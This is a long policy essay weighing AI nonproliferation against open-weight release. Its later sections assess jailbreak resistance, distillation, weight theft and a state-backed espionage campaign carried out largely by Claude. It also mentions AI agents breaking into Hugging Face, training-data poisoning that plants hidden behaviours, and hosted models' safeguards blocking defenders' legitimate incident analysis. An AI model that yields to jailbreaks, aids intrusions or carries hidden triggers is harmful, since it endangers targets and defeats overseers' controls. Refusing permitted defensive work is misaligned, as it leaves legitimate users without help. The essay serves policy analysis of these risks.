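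People may not be able to use the time they gain. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that by 22 May 2026 the software's maintainers had fixed only 75 of these vulnerabilities, and several had asked Anthropic to report new ones more slowly.

Toner also worries that the buffer may be too short. If AI advances very fast, several new dangers could arrive within a few years, perhaps during an economic or international crisis. In that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She still prefers her approach because she expects permanent restriction to fail in those circumstances too.

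Toner's argument covers only misuse. Societies have long experience of adapting to criminals using new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than people. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to losing control of such a machine. She suspects that some supporters of nonproliferation worry more about this danger but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. When she presses them, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two, which is close to what she wants.

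### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on access act on the spread. Adaptation takes as given which capabilities exist and who has them, and acts on the last three stages, where someone could still interrupt an attack after the capability has spread.

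They compare this to climate policy, where countries cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. About 27% of climate spending goes to adaptation. They think work on the most advanced AI systems has concentrated too heavily on controlling the models.

One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Suppose the target is a city's power grid. The first type of measure is meant to *avoid* the attack by making it harder or riskier to attempt. Countries could agree to help each other track and prosecute the attackers, and security agencies could get better at spotting intruders in the grid's computers before they do anything.

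If the group attacks anyway, the aim is to *defend* the grid so that the attack fails or does less damage. The operator could use AI to find and fix flaws in its own software, and companies could warn each other as soon as they notice something suspicious.

If the power does go out, the remaining task is to *remedy* the harm. A hospital with backup generators can keep treating patients, and engineers who have practised restarting the grid can do it faster. Compensation can spread the financial cost. These measures still help when access controls fail, because they work whether the attackers used a stolen model, a downloaded one or no AI at all.

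Bernardi and colleagues use the example to show how the categories work, without claiming that these measures are the best ones. They define resilience as the capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether the responses work. This also takes money and organisation, often across several countries. They point out that societies took decades to act on the harm from smoking. AI may leave far less time, and its effects can be harder to trace.

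### How fast does a dangerous ability get cheaper?

Lasting nonproliferation and Toner's approach involve many of the same measures in the first year. Both include keeping a model that could help design a pandemic virus off the open internet and spending money on defence. They differ later, when governments have to choose between extending the controls to smaller and smaller computers and accepting that the capability has spread.

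How soon that choice arrives depends on how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper. If a small group had to wait 20 years before it could afford a model that could help it attack a power grid, chip controls could do much of what uranium controls do. If it had to wait only two, as Toner's estimate suggests, governments would barely have time to set up the controls. Bernardi and colleagues give an early example that fits her estimate. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

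For cyberattacks, the time gained by restricting access may already be running out. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers from this that the agencies no longer think anyone can reserve powerful offensive tools for well-meaning users. Restrictions may gain more time against biological attacks, since an attacker still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

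How fast a capability gets cheaper also has to be compared with how fast defences can improve. A two-year delay may be plenty for a browser that updates itself every few weeks, but a water treatment plant that has gone 15 years without a security update would need much longer. Such a plant is also the kind of target that Hendrycks and colleagues most want to protect.

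## The case for open release and stronger defences

Old power stations and waterworks need better protection whatever governments do about AI. Supporters of open release think most of the effort should go into that protection. They would generally let developers publish model weights, and would work on making attacks fail or do less damage.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue for much of this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change society as electricity did, over decades and with people still in control. They accept that hackers and bioterrorists will use AI, but they reject nonproliferation because they think it would fail and leave society weaker in the meantime.

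### One chokepoint

Nonproliferation works only while a few organisations control the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach brittle, since someone could leak the weights or an adversary could learn to train an equivalent model. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that a single discovery that made training much cheaper might be enough to end that control. A country that had relied on restriction would then have few other defences. It would also have fewer models, so a flaw in one could expose every product built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many Windows machines.

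They also expect the controls to become harsher. AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and rivals can match the best models within months. Limits on chip exports don't stop people from using a model that is already online. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would therefore have to restrict open-weight models and even API access to capable hosted ones. That would require licences, and officials would decide which models companies could release. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and whether they would limit the movement of AI researchers between countries. They point out that the United States once tried to control encryption software and eventually gave up.

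They call such measures "extraordinary" for three reasons. The government acts before anyone has shown the harm, it restricts companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, and it often bypasses the normal process of making laws. The more of these reasons apply, the stronger they think the justification should be.

This argument is strongest when a government wants to deny a capability permanently. A government that wants only a short delay can use just the mildest measures, and Kapoor and Narayanan have few objections to those. They call chip export controls a modest intervention and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, which is also the purpose of Toner's adaptation buffer.

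### Stopping the attack instead of the model

A model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, where a criminal sends an employee a convincing email to steal a password. The criminal might ask a model to collect details from the employee's social media profile and then write a persuasive message, but a marketer might ask for the same things.

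They would therefore concentrate on defences that work after the model has answered. Email filters can catch phishing messages, browsers can block fake websites, and companies can train their staff. For biological weapons, they would control dangerous materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They still see some value in training models to refuse harmful requests, because refusals deter casual attackers.

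The argument fits phishing unusually well. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a virus more contagious, so a model has a better chance of recognising that request as malicious than a request for a phishing email.

Kapoor and Narayanan's historical evidence comes from automated bug-finding tools. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it crash. These tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone, including attackers, could download them. Even so, they came to be used mainly for defence. The cybersecurity industry paid for much of their development, and a company testing its own software has better access to it than an outsider. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that society's adjustment to internet attacks was rough, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search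 engines.

A fuzzer, though, mostly finds crashes, and turning a crash into an attack usually takes an expert. The best current models can write the exploit too, so they could help an unskilled attacker far more than a fuzzer does. Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes them, and software maintainers are already falling behind.

### Who will build the defences?

A government can restrict a few AI companies by executive order. To make a country more resilient, it has to pass laws, find money and get many agencies to cooperate, and then thousands of separate organisations have to change their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little of this, and that the American government isn't known for doing it well. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as places that lack proper defences, and consider the AI companies' own programmes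 for defenders important but insufficient. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* quotes a warning from Dario Marino, a fellow there, that the firms most at risk of cyberattack also underinvest in defence.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI very slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, often decades after it becomes available, and so AI won't transform the economy quickly. But their theory also suggests that a hospital will be slow to use AI to protect itself, while a criminal gang can start using a new model the day it comes out. The 2026 essay concedes that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Attackers can also choose their targets, so even if nine hospitals in ten had excellent security, a gang could attack the tenth.

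Supporters of open release answer that restriction can't protect the hospital for long either. If open-weight models are only months behind restricted ones, the hospital will soon face the same attack, and better defences will protect it for longer than a temporary ban. This is a good reason to start spending on defences now, but a weaker reason to publish a dangerous model before that spending has had any effect.

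### The marginal risk test

Releasing a dangerous model may not make the world much more dangerous, because attackers may already have something just as good. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test based on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools, such as hosted models or a web search. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should judge the risks of openness this way.

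The test has six steps, which Kapoor and colleagues apply to the use of open models to find software flaws:

1. *Identify the threat.* The attackers could be anyone from a lone hacker to a government.
2. *Assess the existing risk.* It was already serious, since an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to worry about all of them. Attackers also had fuzzers and other free tools.
3. *Assess the existing defences.* Companies use several layers of security and pay people who report bugs.
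4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case where attackers had successfully used an open model for this. A provider can monitor a hosted model more easily, but might not be able to tell attackers from defenders.
5. *Ask how easily defenders could respond.* They could use the same models, and they know their own systems better.
6. *State the assumptions.* Defenders had to keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and improvements in AI couldn't dramatically favour attackers.

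They concluded that the marginal risk was low. That was more than two years ago, and the assumptions in the last step look less reliable today. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the test, now write that AI "might once again upset the offense-defense balance" in cybersecurity.

The test doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. Open image models let people with no editing skill make these images, sometimes on a phone, and users can easily remove the safeguards. The team also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out parts of the analysis, so those six don't establish whether open models added to the risk.

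OpenAI made a similar comparison before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it. That version beat OpenAI's hosted o3 model on only one of the company's biology tests, by one point. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, but on most tests an existing one came close to the version OpenAI planned to publish. The researchers concluded that the release would add little to the biological risk. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and written tests like these don't measure practical laboratory work.

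Even a sound result applies only to one model at one time. If ten developers each publish a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully claim to have added little, but the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first.

A released model can also become more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that later improvements can give it abilities that nobody saw in the original safety tests. Someone might connect it to better software tools, for example, or fine-tune it on new data. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cautions that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, and notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. Since a publisher can't withdraw the model if the risk grows, it has to judge before release what people will be able to do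 with it for years to come.

The result also depends on what the evaluator compares the model with. A hosted model may be just as capable, but an attacker can't use that capability if the model's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues rightly insist that evaluators test those safeguards instead of assuming that closed models are safer.

They also admit that the test isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of, and it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits.

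### What people gain from open weights

The technology industry set out those benefits in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The release of Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley, and American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Amazon, Google and Meta. Anthropic didn't sign. Willison (2026) points out in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI signed late.

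Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Google and OpenAI keep their best models on their servers, and the letter doesn't commit them to publishing anything.

One benefit is outside scrutiny. The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, where many people can look for flaws, and argue that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. The shortage of research access to hosted models shows that this advantage is real. But nobody can read a trillion weights line by line, as programmers can read source code. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 proposal from the Manhattan Institute, cites research showing that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can plant a hidden behaviour in a model. It may be impossible to confirm that a downloaded model has no such behaviour.

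Open weights also offer privacy, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for sensitive data and regulated work. Users don't need a provider's approval either. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team asked leading hosted models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The Manhattan Institute describes how the team completed the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

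This supports the letter's claim that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. But defenders would be better off if attackers didn't have those models. Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that both sides having the same model is a bad outcome, though not as bad as attackers having a better one.

Open release lowers prices because any company with enough servers can offer a published model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. Startups can also build on the model without paying to train one. Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) quotes Gail Slater, then the head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, saying that this "removes a significant barrier to entry for startups". Kapoor and colleagues caution that open models do little about the handful of companies that dominate chips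 and computing.

Finally, open weights make countries and companies less dependent on a supplier. After the United States temporarily limited the distribution of American models in June, a foreign government had good reason to want a model that nobody could switch off. Users can also decide for themselves what a model should refuse, instead of accepting one company's rules.

Much of this independence currently comes from Chinese models. According to the Manhattan Institute, they made up 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. It also cites a test by the security company CrowdStrike, in which the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned a topic sensitive in China, such as Tibet. Buyers who leave an American host for a Chinese model may therefore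 be replacing the American government's influence with the Chinese government's.

### Between a ban and unrestricted release

Because Anthropic did not sign the letter, some people accused it of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei denied this in a post on Anthropic's website. He agreed with much of the letter and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing to stop terrorists or the Chinese military.

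He disagrees that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a biological virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and limits on chip sales to China. The tests would work only if China took part.

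The same test could be harder on open developers than on companies that host their models. If a hosted model shows dangerous skill in biology, its developer can add filters and monitor users. The developer of an open model has to remove the skill or find safeguards that users can't strip out, which is much harder. A mandatory test could amount to a ban on publishing the most dangerous models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, worry that safety rules will protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic would gain from such rules, but that doesn't settle whether its fears about biology are right.

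Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, thinks no law can deal with catastrophic risks while letting anyone publish any open model, whatever it can do, and that some opponents of regulation want both.

The Manhattan Institute suggests giving the leading American AI companies the protection from antitrust law that they want, so they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, provided each model first passed an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. The institute thinks such models exist but accepts that the range may be narrow. It could shrink as Chinese models improve, since an American model would need to be more capable to compete.

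*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls on the American government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues for having both open and closed models, and denies that open ones are inherently less secure.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticise nonproliferation, but they are also cautious about open release. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend some measures whatever happens, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They put open releases in a separate group because these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if their forecast for the technology is wrong. They advise governments to pursue measures in this second group "cautiously" and be ready to change course, though a change would affect only later releases.

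## Whether the controls on a hosted model hold

A developer that hosts its model can change the rules at any time, but this helps only if people can't get around them. A user may coax the model into giving help it should refuse. Someone the developer has banned may sign up under another name. A rival may copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. The weights may also leak or be stolen.

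### Forbidden help

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, works on many different harmful requests, so the attacker doesn't have to start again with each question. Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) search for universal jailbreaks by posing as attackers.

By December 2025, AISI had found a jailbreak for every system it had tested. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a jailbroken model gives forbidden answers almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. But the attacks have become much harder to find. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older model, using a publicly known weakness. The newer one took more than seven hours and required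 a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer, and cautions that a forbidden answer may still be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

Biology is one of the best-defended subjects. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI needed five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much work each company does on its defences.

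Attackers also get better tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. The Decoder reports that AISI researchers later developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

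Tests of the next model, GPT-5.6, had similar results. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's safety documentation, says AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It then estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, $58 was enough to cover every field tested, and $24 to cover cyberattacks alone. The estimate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for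 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

GPT-5.6 Sol held up here even though AISI had broken GPT-5.6 in every round. By the time of FAR.AI's test, OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses that AISI reported. FAR.AI's software also recombined known techniques, whereas AISI's experts could invent new ones. FAR.AI says that skilled attackers would probably find many more ways in, and that it held back some of its own attacks.

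An attacker can also choose the least protected model that is capable enough. Fable's safeguards don't stop an attack that Grok can help with for $24. They matter most for tasks that Fable can do and poorly defended models can't.

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of at least one success with Astra, compared with more than 99% with Sol.

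Those odds are only a rough guide. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that guard the public version, so a real attacker has to get past those too. A host may also notice ten suspicious attempts and close the account. But OpenAI designed many of the prompts to defeat its earlier models, which makes the improvement look larger than it is.

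Models can also become less resistant to jailbreaks. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it disclosed that this had happened during development and that it had adjusted what the model refuses. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for saying so plainly but thinks the adjustment only partly solved the problem.

Meanwhile, the models that safeguards must control are becoming more capable. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards and tested whether they could break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol never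 succeeded. A jailbreak for the newer model would therefore be worth far more to a criminal, and safeguards that take seven hours to defeat may be inadequate for it even if they were adequate for a model that couldn't break into a company.

The best safeguards therefore deter casual users and delay skilled ones. AISI has published nothing to suggest that these safeguards can stop a determined expert from getting help from a model.

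### What the safeguards cost everyone else

A developer could stop nearly all misuse by refusing every question about biology or computer security, but this would also block legitimate requests. In practice, it has to decide how many of those it is willing to block.

Malicious requests are rare, so even an accurate filter will mostly block legitimate ones. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 malicious ones and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 105 legitimate requests for every malicious one.

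*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of an early version of its classifiers on 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate in ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by almost a quarter.

That works out at only 3,800 extra refusals in a million conversations, but they fall unevenly. People planning holidays will hardly ever set off a filter for biological weapons, while people studying viruses may do so every week. Hugging Face's security team had the same trouble when it investigated July's break-in.

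Developers have since reduced some of these errors. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer requests than its predecessor with no loss of protection. If that is right, many of the older version's blocks added no protection.

OpenAI warned before Astra's release that extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no obvious connection to security. Someone using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a company runs through the API stops. OpenAI didn't say how often this would happen. Its tests suggest that Astra itself refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models did, so much of the inconvenience probably comes from the monitoring around it.

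Vetted access is supposed to spare defenders these interruptions, but developers become more cautious as their models become more capable. When it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for a smaller group that it had approved separately, under a programme called Daybreak Red.

### Banned users with new names

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. The company concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using the tool to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China. The attackers had claimed to work for a security company testing its clients' defences.

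Anthropic described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making only a handful of important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers, such as claiming to have found login details that didn't work.

Monitoring caught the group, but only after the group had broken into a small number of its targets. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it identified them, warning the affected organisations and contacting the authorities. It later expanded its detection systems and improved its classifiers for cyberattacks.

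Outsiders cannot verify much of this account. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other organisations would need to look for the same intruders.

If the account is accurate, the evidence for controlled interfaces is mixed. The host could see the attack, stop it and warn the victims, but the restriction had failed to protect the organisations that the group had already entered.

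Stricter identity checks, like those Anthropic now applies to individual defenders, would make false accounts harder to set up and should stop people who invent a name or buy a stolen password. An intelligence service can get past them more easily by having a real employee apply with a real passport and a plausible job at a front company.

### Copying a model through its answers

To distil a hosted model, a copier sends it many questions or tasks, saves the replies and trains its own model on them until that model tends to produce similar replies. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a legitimate method.

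In that statement, dated 23 February, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had created about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and exchanged more than 16 million messages and replies with Claude. Anthropic said this breached its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions.

AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on programming and the use of software tools, and DeepSeek on reasoning. All three reached Claude through commercial proxy services. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a host that looked at one account at a time might see nothing unusual.

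These are one company's allegations against its competitors. TechInformed reported soon afterwards that none of the three had responded publicly or to journalists. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the line between such an attack and standard industry practice isn't always clear.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the three companies' models improved. Earlier research suggests that the improvement depends on what the copier asks. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the replies rated the copies highly because the copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident style. But the copies had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples hardly covered.

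A copier who concentrates on one skill can do much better. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a smaller model on about 800,000 examples made with R1, its most capable reasoning model at the time. The smaller model scored 72.6% on an American school mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, without examples from R1, the model scored only 47%.

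DeepSeek could train on R1's full reasoning, which outside copiers usually can't see because hosts often show customers only a summary of it, or none at all. Even so, MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would be about 16 times as many examples as DeepSeek used, so they could plausibly have transferred a good deal of programming skill.

Dangerous skills should be harder to copy directly, because a rival that wants its model to write exploits as well as Claude does needs Claude to write many exploits. Each request has to get past the classifiers. But skill at ordinary programming also helps with hacking, and no host can refuse ordinary programming questions. Developers can only make collecting answers in bulk slower and easier to spot. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2.

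### Leaked and stolen weights

Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023. Applicants had to explain who they were, and Meta decided case by case whether to send them the weights. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that anyone could use to download the weights. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people had already saved and shared too many for this to work.

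In January 2024, an employee of a Mistral customer with early access leaked a compressed version of one of the company's unpublished models. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was genuine.

In both cases the developer had given other people a copy of the weights, so the leaks are evidence against sharing weights with approved users, which Shevlane had warned about. They are weaker evidence about hosting, because to take the weights of a properly hosted model, someone has to break into the developer's systems or already work there.

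The usual way to describe protection against this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from RAND, an American research institute. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels, each based on the most capable attacker it should stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
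| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a malicious employee | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

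Google uses this scale in its safety framework. The 2025 versions recommended level 2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. These are targets for future models, and outsiders can't tell from them how secure Google's systems are today.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the stronger protection it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic intended it to stop criminal gangs, activist hackers and most employees acting alone, but did not claim it would stop the most sophisticated insiders or governments with a programme aimed specifically at Anthropic. This is roughly level 3. One measure limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. At one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, which would give the security team time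 to notice.

Developers have improved their security this year but haven't published a new rating. OpenAI now encrypts the saved copies of Astra's weights and has tightened control over who can use them. Anthropic postponed its next training run partly to improve security, but it had thousands of security issues to fix, so it was probably some way from level 5.

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that companies can't keep out a superpower, hosting can keep the weights from terrorists and most criminals as long as security holds, but it can only make theft slower and more expensive for a major government.

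### Which failures a developer can repair

The industry has begun to treat jailbreaks like other software flaws, which companies rank by severity and then fix. The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks that involve cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, each jailbreak is scored from zero to three on four questions: how much ability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak scores zero for ability gained if existing tools already offer the same help. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

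A scale like this makes sense because a developer can recover from a jailbreak. It can block the technique for all users at once, so the next attacker has to find another. The host can also close false accounts. These fixes don't undo the harm already done, but the developer still controls the model.

Distillation is harder to undo. The host can cut off the copier's accounts to keep it from learning more, but can't remove what the copier's model has already learned. The host's next model will be better, so the copier will have to start collecting outputs again to keep up. The host can therefore still delay the copier, as long as the copier keeps its own model private. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all published weights, and once an ability they copied is in a published model, no one can withdraw it.

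If someone steals a model's weights, the developer permanently loses control over that model, even if the thief is a spy agency that keeps the file secret. The developer can then only protect its next model better.

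## How nuclear technology is restricted, and how far AI resembles it

Nuclear controls depend heavily on the fact that theft of nuclear material leaves a measurable shortage. If a thief takes eight kilograms of plutonium from a plant, an inspector can discover the loss by measuring what remains. But a thief can copy an AI model's weights file and leave the original in place, so the developer may never notice.

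People often propose regulating AI the way nuclear technology is regulated. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes and rejects these proposals.

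### Electricity without a reactor

Anyone who boils an electric kettle in France is probably using nuclear power, but only specialists handle the uranium and run the reactors, under several layers of control.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses both the company that runs a nuclear plant and each person who works the reactor's controls. These operators have to pass a written exam and an operating test. Fences and armed guards protect the site, and the commission regularly stages mock attacks to test whether the guards can stop them.

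The operator also records every delivery of fuel, every movement of nuclear material inside the plant and all material that leaves. Inspectors compare these records with what they find on site. In countries without nuclear weapons, the IAEA carries out such inspections to check that nobody has moved material from a civil plant into a weapons programme. It calls this work safeguards.

Offering a model through an API is like selling electricity from a nuclear reactor, in that customers get the output without touching the system that produces it. But electricity is the same for every customer, and using a lot of it brings no one closer to owning a reactor. A model's answers vary, and one of them may be a working exploit. Millions of them can also be used to train a rival model. An AI provider therefore can't ignore what customers do with its product the way an electricity company can.

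Nuclear technology and AI also differ in who makes and enforces the rules. A nuclear regulator can refuse an operator a licence or shut down its plant. AI companies mostly write their own rules about who may use their models, and judge for themselves whether they have followed those rules.

### How to count plutonium

In its 2022 glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacturing. The IAEA also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

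| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds, 1–3 months from used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Low-enriched uranium (less than 20% uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

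Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises its share. Most nuclear power stations use fuel enriched to 5% or less, while bombs usually need about 90%.

The IAEA counts only the uranium-235 in enriched uranium. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That stockpile contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or between 10 and 11 significant quantities at 25 kilograms each.

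To check a plant, inspectors start with what it held at the last count, add what has arrived and subtract what has left. Suppose a plant began the year with 60 kilograms of plutonium, received 25 and shipped 30. It should now hold 55. If inspectors measure 54.6, the missing 0.4 kilograms may be a measurement error or residue in the pipes. If they measure 46, 9 kilograms are missing, which is more than a significant quantity.

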